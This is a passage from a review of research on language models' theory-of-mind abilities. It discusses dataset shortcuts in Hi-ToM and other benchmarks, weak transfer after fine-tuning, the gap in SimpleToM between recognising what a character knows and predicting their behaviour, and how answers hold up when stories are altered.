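After training on the first three orders, the model did best on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, which it had never practised, scoring 94.2%. Each question has 15 options, so guessing would give less than 7%. But the model also got a quarter of the questions about a single belief wrong, which is hard to explain if training had taught it to follow nested beliefs, so the high score may not be evidence that this skill carried over.

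There is even less reason to think that the model trained only on fourth-order questions understands them. Its first-order accuracy fell by about 31 points, to 35.0%. Someone who can work out what Nathan thinks Emma thinks should also be able to work out what Nathan thinks. Sarangi and Salam infer that the model exploited some regularity in Hi-ToM's templates that becomes more reliable at higher orders, though they didn't identify it.

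### A rule for skipping the nesting

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also reports this inversion and offers a possible explanation. A model trained on Hi-ToM scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones. The researchers checked the stories by hand and found that the answer was nearly always the object's location when the outermost character left the scene. In a question about what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, the outermost character is Nathan, and the rule doesn't depend on Emma or Jack. It correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions overall and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

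This led them to audit eight theory-of-mind datasets. They gave a language model a small sample of solved questions, asked it to suggest shortcuts, and turned each suggestion into a program with no learning in it. They then ran each program *h* on *n* other questions from the dataset and calculated its accuracy,

A(h) = (1/n) Σ 1{h(x) = y},

which is the share of questions *x* for which the program's output matches the gold answer *y*. They compared it with A₀, which is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A dataset failed if any rule satisfied

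A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

Another check looked for giveaways in the wording, such as the length of an option or the words it shares with the story. For each such feature *Z*, the researchers calculated how much it reveals about whether an option is correct (*Y*):

I(Z; Y) / H(Y), with I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))].

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether an option is correct before the feature is known. The ratio is 0 if the feature gives no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines whether the option is correct. A dataset failed if the ratio, averaged over the features, reached 0.15.

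Four datasets failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. The four that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO (conversations between characters played by language models) and two datasets with videos, MMToM and MuMA-ToM.

| Dataset | Rules | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost character left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Give the only or most prominent room, or else the last container mentioned | 87% |
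| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if the excerpt mentions their name; reject any option saying the text "does not provide" the answer | 86% of the questions the rules cover |
| ToMi | Give the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 75% |

Some of these rules are not shortcuts in the ordinary sense. If a ToMi question asks where the apple really is, the last container is the right answer because the apple is there. The rule shows that ToMi contains factual questions as well as questions about beliefs, as its designers intended. The same is true of ExploreToM stories that mention only one room. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced that dataset, defines a question as "interesting" only if the answer depends on which person it asks about. Questions about the only room in a story don't meet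 that definition, so anyone who wants a harder test can filter them out. The rules for Hi-ToM and FANToM are more damaging, because they answer questions about beliefs without tracking what anyone believes.

The thresholds are also uneven. A dataset with 15 equally common answers fails if a rule is right 27% of the time, while a balanced two-option dataset fails only if a rule reaches 70%. This doesn't affect Hi-ToM, whose rule is far above both figures. It matters more for the datasets that passed, where weaker rules may exist. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may have missed some shortcuts.

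### Does the rule explain the inversion?

The location rule explains why a model might find fourth-order questions no harder than first-order ones, but it doesn't fully explain Sarangi and Salam's results. The rule is close to the correct method for first-order questions, because the outermost character is the only character and people usually do think an object is where it was when they left. If Hi-ToM contains equal numbers of all four orders, the rule's 95% overall accuracy means it must be right on about 91% of first- and second-order questions. Zhong and colleagues' trained model roughly fits that pattern. A model that had learned the rule from fourth-order questions should also have done well on first-order ones, but Sarangi and Salam's model scored 35.0%. It must have learned something narrower, perhaps a habit tied to the wording of nested questions.

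In other studies, results depended heavily on the details of training. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that a model with only half a billion parameters reached 88% on fourth-order questions after ordinary fine-tuning on answers without written reasoning. A larger model scored slightly higher on Hi-ToM after fine-tuning on answers (86.5%) than after reinforcement learning (84.5%). But in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B reached only 46% after training on 720 Hi-ToM questions, or 57% when it had to write an if-then rule about the characters before answering. A shortcut that takes one sentence to state can evidently be hard for a model to find, so neither the existence of a shortcut in a dataset nor a high partial-input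 score is enough to show that a given model uses the shortcut.

### After training on ExploreToM and on OpenToM

Zhong and colleagues next compared training a model on a flawed dataset with training it on one that had passed their audit. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Answers only" means ordinary fine-tuning, and "RL" means reinforcement learning with written reasoning. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

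| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| ExploreToM, answers only | 95.8% | 34.2% | – | – |
| ExploreToM, RL | 94.3% | 35.3% | – | – |
| OpenToM, answers only | 63.5% | – | 83.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenToM, RL | 71.0% | – | 89.1% | 70.4% |

When Zhong and colleagues trained a model on ExploreToM, it scored almost perfectly on that dataset, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by more than eight points, whichever training method they used. Sarangi and Salam had found almost the same fall, from 44.4% to 37.1%. When Zhong and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on OpenToM, the model improved on both of the other datasets, and they conclude that earlier failures of transfer were largely due to the training data.

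The fall in Hi-ToM scores is decent evidence that training on ExploreToM had not taught the model to track beliefs. A model that had learned to do so would do well on Hi-ToM whether or not there was an easier way to the answers. Naming the last container mentioned would give wrong answers whenever someone moved the object after the character had left. A rise would have shown little, because Hi-ToM has the worst shortcut of the eight datasets and the model might only have found the location rule.

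The evidence of successful transfer is weaker. Simple rules can mostly solve ExploreToM, so the nine-point gain there may reflect better tracking of objects and rooms. The remaining evidence is from ToMATO, where training on OpenToM raised accuracy by 2.9 points. That is about an eighth of the 22.5-point gain from training on ToMATO itself, which raised accuracy from 67.5% to 90.0%. Fine-tuning on OpenToM's answers instead lowered accuracy on ToMATO by more than ten points.

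Zhong and colleagues did not test the two training sets on the same third benchmark, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of tests. Sarangi and Salam provide some of the missing evidence. Their model's OpenToM accuracy barely changed after training on ExploreToM, from 59.2% to 60.0%. But they used fewer training questions, a different learning algorithm and a learning rate one-fortieth as high.

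There is some evidence against blaming ExploreToM. Sclar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it, and the model's ToMi score rose by 27 points. ToMi's stories closely resemble ExploreToM's, and the last-container rule works for some questions in both, so the gain could come from a shortcut that carried over. They also found that fine-tuning helps only if the questions require theory of mind rather than keeping track of objects. If so, the mixture of questions may matter more than which dataset they come from.

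Transfer within a dataset went better. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on OpenToM's first-order questions alone, its second-order accuracy rose from 45.7% to 74.3%. Training on both orders raised it to 87.7%, so first-order questions alone produced about two-thirds of that gain. On Hi-ToM, Sarangi and Salam's first-order training raised second-order accuracy by only eight points and lowered fourth-order accuracy by seven. Models trained by reinforcement learning also lost little accuracy when the stories' setting changed. GPT-5 rewrote OpenToM's household stories to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport without changing their logic, and accuracy fell by one point, compared with seven for the model trained on answers alone.

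In a related test, GPT-5 made small edits to the stories to change the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. These averages imply that the model got both versions right in at least 89.1 + 81.2 − 100 = 70.3% of the pairs, which is 79% of the stories whose original version it got right. The minimum for the model trained on answers alone is 59%. A model that relied entirely on cues unaffected by the edits could not have reached either figure.

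So a small model trained on belief questions can apply some of what it learns to questions with a new setting, an extra layer of belief or an edited fact, as long as they come from the same family. Much less carries over to a different family of questions.

### Reading the chains of thought

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, so Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score the reasoning their models wrote before answering. After training on OpenToM, the average score for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 out of ten. After training on ExploreToM, it fell from 4.5 to 1.0, even though nearly all the answers were correct. In one example, a model trained on flawed data was asked what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks about some beans. It worked out what Jack had seen and then attributed Jack's belief to Emma and Nathan as well.

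A low consistency score doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because a model doesn't have to write down how it reached an answer. But reinforcement learning rewarded only the format and the final answer, so if coherent reasoning had helped the model get ExploreToM questions right, training should have encouraged it. Instead, the reasoning got worse while the answers improved, so it probably contributed little to them. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning also did slightly better on ExploreToM than with it (96.1% against 94.3%), which supports the same conclusion, but it did ten points worse on OpenToM.

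The researchers also gave the trained model's reasoning to the untrained model, with the final answer removed. The untrained model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, though perhaps only because it gave the answer away. For example, if the reasoning ends with the observation that Sophie never saw the onion move, the untrained model has little left to work out. Oh and colleagues ran a similar test by giving GPT-4o mini the if-then rules that their models wrote. Rules from larger models mostly helped it, but rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer made it less accurate. Writing rules had still generally helped the small models themselves, so a small model can apparently get more answers right by writing a rule even when the rule is bad.

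Zhong and colleagues found further support in the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the input it draws on as it writes. Three doctoral students marked the sentences that settle the answer in 100 stories. In 89 stories, the three sentences the trained model attended to most included every marked sentence or, where the students had marked more than three, were all marked. But the researchers give no matching figure for the untrained model or the one trained on answers alone, so it is unclear how much of this came from training. Attending to a sentence also doesn't guarantee using it correctly. About half of the trained model's remaining errors involved losing track of whose belief, or which object, the question was about.

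### Broader data and larger models

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) write in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* that fine-tuning on theory-of-mind datasets often makes models generalize worse, and they look for ways to improve answers without training. In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead built a dataset specifically for training. They systematically combined social factors into 6,912 kinds of situation and generated 27,648 questions from them. Reinforcement learning on these questions improved several families of models on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social commonsense.

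This is the most promising result for transfer to questions like Social IQa's, because none of the training questions came from the benchmarks. It is less clear that the models learned about people in particular. Their scores in mathematics, science and logic also rose, which suggests that some of the benefit came from better general reasoning. A fair comparison would train an identical model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on non-social puzzles and see how much its social scores improved.

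An isolated success is also weak evidence of transfer until it is repeated. Sarangi and Salam report in the published version of their study, retitled *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), that accuracy on held-out benchmarks sometimes improved. But the gains came at unpredictable points in training, and a gain on one held-out benchmark didn't extend to the others. A researcher who happened to test during one of these gains, on a single new benchmark, could easily report transfer that wasn't there.

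Sarangi and Salam, Zhong and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues trained models with between half a billion and 14 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Larger models might pick up the same shortcuts faster, or they might need them less. The older commonsense experiments give slight reason for optimism, since the larger models in *UNICORN on RAINBOW* gained more from transfer than the smaller ones did. But the largest model in that comparison had 770 million parameters, so applying the result to today's large models is a big extrapolation.

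## Does a right answer to one question carry over to the next about the same situation?

The most direct way to test for question-specific reasoning is to keep the story the same and change only the question. If a model answers one question correctly and contradicts itself on the next, an unfamiliar story can't explain the failure.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ran this test with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

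- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind, or recognising what someone knows or believes. The behaviour and judgment questions test applied theory of mind, or using that understanding to predict or assess what the person does.

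The stories cover ten everyday reasons why someone might not know something, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods or the contents of a locked phone. Four language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept less than a third of them. To be kept, a story needed three crowdworkers to agree that the character wouldn't notice the crucial fact, and that one of the two possible actions fitted a character who knew it and the other fitted a character who didn't. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which could hint at who knows what.

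The table gives results for nine of the 21 models. Results for the later models come from an updated version of the paper. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
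| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 recognised that the character was unaware in 98.5% of the stories but predicted the matching behaviour in only 64.4%. So in at least 34% of the stories, it answered that the character didn't know something but predicted that they would act as if they did. GPT-4o did this in at least 46%.

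A lower score on a later question doesn't prove much, because that question may be harder. To judge whether someone acted reasonably, for example, a reader has to work out what that person knew without being asked about it. Gu and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers answer all three questions for 50 stories, five of each kind. People's accuracy stayed fairly steady across the questions and fell far less than the models' did. Fifty answers per question are too few to detect a small drop, but almost certainly enough to detect one as large as GPT-5's. People had an advantage because the researchers had already removed stories that crowdworkers disagreed about. This advantage was smaller for the judgment question, since those crowdworkers had rated only awareness and behaviour.

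### Why the scores fall below chance

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its answers would give 84.7%. Some small models scored close to chance, such as Ministral 8B at 50.0% and Llama 3.2 3B at 49.8%. GPT-4o must be responding to something in the stories that consistently leads it to the wrong option.

The most likely explanation is that the model judges the act using all the facts in the story. The story says the chips are mouldy, and buying mouldy chips is a bad idea, so the model calls Mary's purchase unreasonable. GPT-4o's written reasoning on another story fits this explanation. In that story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, because "the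 neighbor's primary concern would likely be safety". Its reasoning never mentioned whether the neighbour knew about the snake, though it answered correctly when asked about that directly.

The wording of the judgment question may push models in the same direction. The full version includes the fact that Mary paid for the chips and did not report the mould. In ordinary conversation, mentioning that someone failed to report a problem suggests that they knew about it. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three strong models and concluded that the wording wasn't the cause, because no model exceeded 30% with any of them. However, all the alternatives they list keep the contrast with what Mary would have done had she known. Asking only whether it was reasonable to pay would be a better check. People's steadier results suggest that the contrast doesn't mislead them, but it could still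 partly explain why models err so consistently in one direction.

A few gold answers are also debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who can't see it invites him to a volleyball tournament, expecting him to accept enthusiastically. The gold answer is that this expectation is reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the coworker shouldn't assume enthusiasm, whether or not they know about the bite, which is a fair point. But these few cases can't explain why a model would get three-quarters of the judgments wrong.

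### What a reminder changes

Gu and colleagues next tried to improve the models' answers by changing the prompt. In one experiment, they included the awareness question and the model's own answer to it before asking about behaviour or judgment. They also asked the models to reason step by step, with and without a hint to consider what each person is aware of. Each cell below gives the behaviour score followed by the judgment score.

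| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with the hint | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder, reasoning and hint | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

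The reminder gave Claude only a related question and its own answer to it, yet Claude's behaviour score rose by 30 points and its judgment score by 59. This is good evidence that Claude already had most of what it needed and wasn't using it. Step-by-step reasoning without the hint helped much less, probably because a model can reason at length about snakes and safety without considering what the neighbour knows. The hint names the missing consideration but doesn't tell the model what any particular character knows, so it doesn't give away the answer as some repairs to altered false-belief stories do.

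The reminder both raises the subject of awareness and supplies an answer. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in a test of the model Jev on 200 of SimpleToM's behaviour questions. Jev chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability instead of writing text.

| What Jev saw before the behaviour question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story only | 65.0% |
| The awareness question without an answer | 80.5% |
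| The awareness question with Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The awareness question with the opposite answer | 75.5% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from simply mentioning the character's awareness. Even a reminder giving the opposite answer, usually the false claim that the character knew, left Jev more accurate than no reminder. So Jev's main difficulty was failing to account for awareness unprompted. The same reminder had mixed effects on four other models of this type, lowering one model's accuracy from 69.5% to 51.5%. That model had answered only 6% of the awareness questions correctly, so the reminder mostly repeated its own mistakes.

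Some stories draw attention to what a character doesn't know without any help from the prompt. In SimpleToM's healthcare stories, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they recognised awareness. In a typical example, a sports therapist knows that a cream contains a banned substance but recommends it to an athlete for the commission. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert when health is involved, but an alert model would presumably predict that the athlete avoids the cream, and the gold answer is that the athlete buys it. A simpler explanation is that a story about someone hiding a fact almost states that the other person doesn't know it. Models still tended to judge the purchase unreasonable.

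### When reminding isn't enough

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models with this gap lack the necessary reasoning or merely fail to use it. They measured the gap as

Δ = A_explicit − A_applied,

where the two terms are a model's accuracy on explicit and applied questions, and tried various kinds of help on three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

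Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of awareness questions correctly, but it predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time without a reminder. A reminder raised this to 63.2%, but unlike Claude, it still got more than a third of the predictions wrong. Putting a related solved question in the prompt raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had learned from the example to consider what people know, it should have improved on both, so the gain was specific to behaviour questions.

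Another benchmark in their study, DynToM, tests whether models can follow how characters' mental states change over a series of scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of those mental states, which is stronger help than a reminder. Llama's overall accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 35.7% to 42.2%. Failing to recall what the characters thought therefore can't have been either model's main problem. Saxena and colleagues caution that the remaining errors don't prove that the models are incapable, since other kinds of help might work. They add that a model that improves with help may have learned the answer from the help rather than already known it.

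The gap also depends heavily on the benchmark. It ranged from 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM, but from −1 to 9 on OpenToM, where questions about characters' attitudes served as a proxy for explicit theory of mind. On DynToM, Qwen was seven points more accurate on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. If models were generally unable to use beliefs, the gap should have been large on all three.

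### How much the awareness answer is worth

The right answer to SimpleToM's awareness question is always no, so a model with a habit of answering "no" would score 100% without inferring anything about Mary or the can. Some of the near-perfect scores in the left-hand column may therefore overstate how well the models infer what a character knows, and the gap would then be smaller than it looks. GPT-3.5 clearly had no such habit when Gu and colleagues tested it. Ruling it out for the other models would require matching stories in which the character does know, for instance because the chips are in a clear bag and the mould is visible.

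For the same reason, the success of the reminder and the hint doesn't prove that models can track what different people know. Chung and colleagues reanalyzed their saved results and found that Jev made exactly the same choices when the prompt always gave "no" as the awareness answer as when it contained Jev's own answers. A model that learned to assume ignorance whenever awareness came up would do very well on SimpleToM but badly on stories with well-informed characters.

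Scores for the same model also vary a lot between studies, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show.

| Study | Mental state | Behaviour and judgment, averaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 88.1% | 46.6% | 42 points |
| Saxena and colleagues | 99.4% | 27.5% | 72 points |
| Chung and colleagues | 82.5% | 56.7% | 26 points |

Chung and colleagues used only 297 of the stories, but that can't explain much of the difference. The scores for GPT-3.5 differ even more. The same version scored 36.5% on awareness in Gu and colleagues' study and 89.6% in Chung and colleagues' study. The prompts are the most likely cause. All three studies found that Llama was better at recognising awareness than at using it, but a single figure for the size of that gap isn't very informative.

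### Newer models and longer reasoning

The gap persists in at least some models released after GPT-5. Chung and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna recognised awareness 87.2% of the time but averaged 31.0% on behaviour and judgment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90.2% and 55.4%. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, averaged 40.9% on behaviour and judgment, which is higher than Luna, so newer models aren't always better. But both 2026 models are cheap, and the researchers ran Luna at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek with its reasoning mode off. The strongest models of late 2026 could do much better if given time to reason.

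Reasoning doesn't always help, though. On SimpleToM, o1-preview beat the later o1 by 25 points on behaviour and 27 on judgment, and raising o1's reasoning effort to high added only about a point to each score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports similar results on other theory-of-mind tests. Qwen3-8B scored 64.8% on ToMATO with reasoning and 70.5% without it, and pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason more lowered their scores. But DeepSeek-R1 had the best judgment score of the 21 models on SimpleToM. Longer reasoning probably helps when a model uses it to consider what the character knows, and it can hurt when the model focuses on facts the character doesn't know.

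### GPT-4 and the curtains

GPT-4 once had the opposite problem, failing a direct question about what someone knew although it had apparently worked out the answer. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave models and people a set of psychological tests, including one on faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

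GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other tests but did much worse on this one. It recognised that Jill would be hurt, then answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered that the speaker did know in only two of their 349 responses.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models couldn't infer what Lisa knew, they could think of the right interpretation but couldn't rank it above the others, or they knew which was most likely but were too cautious to commit to it. They then asked the models whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 got every story right, which supports the third explanation. Its original answer was also literally correct, because the story never states what Lisa knew, though people take the obvious interpretation for granted.

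Because every story contained a faux pas, a model could score 100% on the new question by always answering "didn't know". This was a concern because LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, had outscored people on the original version. So the researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another it suggested that they did, and in a neutral version it suggested neither.

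GPT-4 passed this check. It chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when it was neutral, and "knew" more often when the remark suggested knowledge than when it was neutral. It declined to choose in 42 of 90 neutral cases, compared with 6 where the remark suggested ignorance and 17 where it suggested knowledge. People declined in only 28 of 303 neutral cases, so GPT-4 declined more often than they did, but it sensibly declined most where the story offered the least evidence. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same way whether the remark was neutral or suggested knowledge, so its perfect score probably came from a tendency to answer "didn't know" by default.

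SimpleToM has no equivalent of the version that exposed LLaMA2, the one that suggests knowledge. The two studies also point to different obstacles. A change of wording was enough to get the right answer about Lisa from GPT-4, because the model had only been reluctant to commit to it. The models that misjudged Mary readily committed to the wrong answer, and they improved when directed to what she knew. Both obstacles concern performance more than competence, but they would need different fixes.

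### Scoring the questions together

Average accuracy can hide contradictions between answers about the same story. FANToM, the benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, addresses this with an additional all-or-nothing score, for which a model must answer every question about the same piece of missed information correctly. Such scores are bound to be lower than average accuracy. If a model answers each of five questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is

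0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A fall from 90% to 59% therefore doesn't show that the model is unusually inconsistent. Its all-or-nothing score could range from 50%, if no two errors fell on the same story, to 90%, if errors always fell on the same stories. Consistency is better judged by comparing the actual score with the one that independent errors would produce.

*Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) provides enough data for a rough comparison of this kind. Each story has four possible endings, and several questions ask for the best ending under different conditions. In one story, Cindy fences her garden against groundhogs. The right answer is the ending in which something still eats the vegetables when the question asks what is most likely if there are other hungry animals around, but the good harvest when it asks for the best outcome for her crops. A model that ignores the question and always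 picks the same ending will almost never get every question about a story right. The expected scores below are based on average accuracy and the number of questions per story, assuming that errors are independent.

| | Average accuracy | All questions right | Expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, not trained on the dataset | 60.2% | 19.9% | 19% |
| DeBERTa-large, trained on it | 92.1% | 74.7% | 76% |
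| People | 92.5% | 76.5% | 77% |

The untrained model's lower average accuracy explains almost all of the gap between its all-or-nothing score of 19.9% and the human score of 76.5%. On this benchmark, then, the all-or-nothing score adds almost no information beyond the average. DeBERTa is a small model by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about how newer models would do.

Error consistency is a more precise measure. It asks whether a model tends to get two questions about the same story both right or both wrong, beyond what its accuracies would produce by chance:

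κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on the two questions, and c_obs is the share of stories on which the model gets both right or both wrong. A κ of 1 means the model always gets both right or both wrong, and a κ of 0 means success on one question is unrelated to success on the other.

Gu and colleagues report enough data to calculate κ for Llama 3.1 8B. In 33% of the SimpleToM stories, the model predicted the behaviour wrongly but judged it correctly, and in 17% it did the reverse. In the other 50%, it got both questions right or both wrong. Given its accuracies of 38.5% on prediction and 54.6% on judgement, about 49% would match by chance, so κ is roughly 0.02. Whether Llama correctly predicted what a character would do was almost no guide to whether it judged the behaviour correctly, even though both answers depend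 on what the character knew.

The measure, κ, can't reach 1 if the two accuracies are far apart, and its maximum for GPT-4o's behaviour and judgment scores is about 0.31. High consistency also doesn't prove understanding, because a model that always reasoned as if Mary knew about the mould would be perfectly consistent while getting both questions wrong every time.

Some benchmarks show consistency across questions. In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) showed models clips from cameras that people wore, then asked about the wearer's goal, belief and next action. The models' choices on belief and action questions were highly consistent, so the researchers suggested that improving a model on one type would improve it on the other. The best models scored over 80% on goals, close to people's score of nearly 90%. On beliefs and actions they scored only a little over 50%, while people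 scored 70% and 77%. Those questions were harder for everyone, partly because all the wrong options fitted the wearer's real goal. That explains some of the models' drop, but their scores fell more than people's did.

### Question types on Social IQa

GPT-3, a much older model, was similarly uneven on Social IQa. When Sap and colleagues tested it in 2022, it was 5 to 15 points more accurate on questions about the main character than on questions about others, and it often confused the main character with the others. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money over the summer by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which suits Aubrey. The answer marked correct is that Tracy will want to let Aubrey know that they are appreciated.

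This is weaker evidence than SimpleToM's because it compares different items. Questions about other people may have vaguer contexts or worse distractors, and Sap and colleagues don't break down human accuracy in the same way. GPT-3 was also much less accurate overall than newer models, so we can infer little about their errors from its own.

Social IQa could support a better test because of question-switching. In the item about Alex's spill, asking what Alex needed to do beforehand, instead of what Alex will want to do next, would change the right answer from "mop up" to "have slippery hands", with the same story and options. Researchers could score each pair of questions together. A model that picks the option most strongly associated with the story would choose the same one twice and fail every pair. A model with 80% average accuracy and independent errors would pass about 64% of them.

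## Do answers survive changes to the story?

SimpleToM keeps each story the same and changes the question. Researchers can also keep the question and change the story to test for both kinds of brittleness. The answer should stay the same after some changes, such as adding an irrelevant detail, and reverse after others, such as making an opaque container transparent.

A model fails the first kind of test, where the correct answer stays the same, when an irrelevant change alters its answer. It fails the second, where the correct answer reverses, when it repeats the answer to the familiar version. Passing only one kind is little evidence of sound reasoning, because a model that ignored the story would pass the first by never changing its answer, and a model that switched its answer after any edit would seem to pass the second.

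### Changes that should not matter

One harmless change is to write a new story with the same logic. Strachan and colleagues did this for the published tests they used, so that models couldn't just repeat answers from their training data. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B all did almost perfectly on both the old and new false-belief stories. GPT-4's scores on the faux pas, hinting and non-literal speech tests didn't differ significantly between old and new items, although 15 sessions per model are too few to rule out a small drop. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories than on the originals, even though people found the new ones slightly easier.

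Ullman accidentally found a much smaller change that did affect the answer. In one version of his story about the see-through bag of popcorn, Sam is delighted with her find. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 predicted Sam would love eating chocolate, then traced this to an extra space in the prompt. The model favoured chocolate by 53% to 39% with the extra space, and popcorn by 58% to 36% without it. A space can't affect what Sam sees, so the answer was brittle, though so small a change probably tips the answer only when the two options are already close.

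In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how irrelevant details affect models' answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with Social-R1, a reinforcement learning method that rewards sound intermediate steps as well as right answers. They then took 40 questions that both the trained model and DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly, and added sentences that fitted the story but shouldn't affect the answer. The two models remained about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning. Because both models had originally answered every question correctly, their scores could only fall, and a few answers might have changed even if the researchers had asked the same questions again.

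Writing truly irrelevant details is also hard. In one story, Alex volunteers at youth football clinics, sees an injured favourite player about to return against medical advice, and leaves the stadium. The gold answer is that Alex wants to avoid the distress of seeing the player hurt again. One added sentence describes a flickering scoreboard, which doesn't matter. Another has Alex recall a newsletter about putting long-term health before winning. This makes it more plausible that Alex is frustrated at the coach's disregard for safety, which is one of the wrong options. A model that switched to this option would be responding to a relevant change in the story.

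### Small changes to Social IQa

Scores on Social IQa can change even when researchers change only the instructions. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, GPT-4's score fell from 79% to 72% when it reasoned step by step before picking an option. Wu and colleagues report similar but smaller drops for o3 (from 82.9% to 79.6%) and GPT-5 (from 82.7% to 81.6%), while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 46.2% to 75.7%. Llama's understanding of people can't have changed that much between prompts, so perhaps it often failed to answer in the expected format. A difference of a few points between two models on Social IQa therefore means little unless the prompts match.

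Shapira and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better on questions they could have seen in training. They drew 11 samples of 100 questions from Social IQa's public set and another 11 from a test set its designers had kept secret. Neither model scored significantly differently on the two sets. The researchers call this inconclusive, but with up to 1,100 questions from each set, a gap of five points or more would probably have shown up. Memorised answers to specific questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's score, though similar questions in its training data could still have helped.

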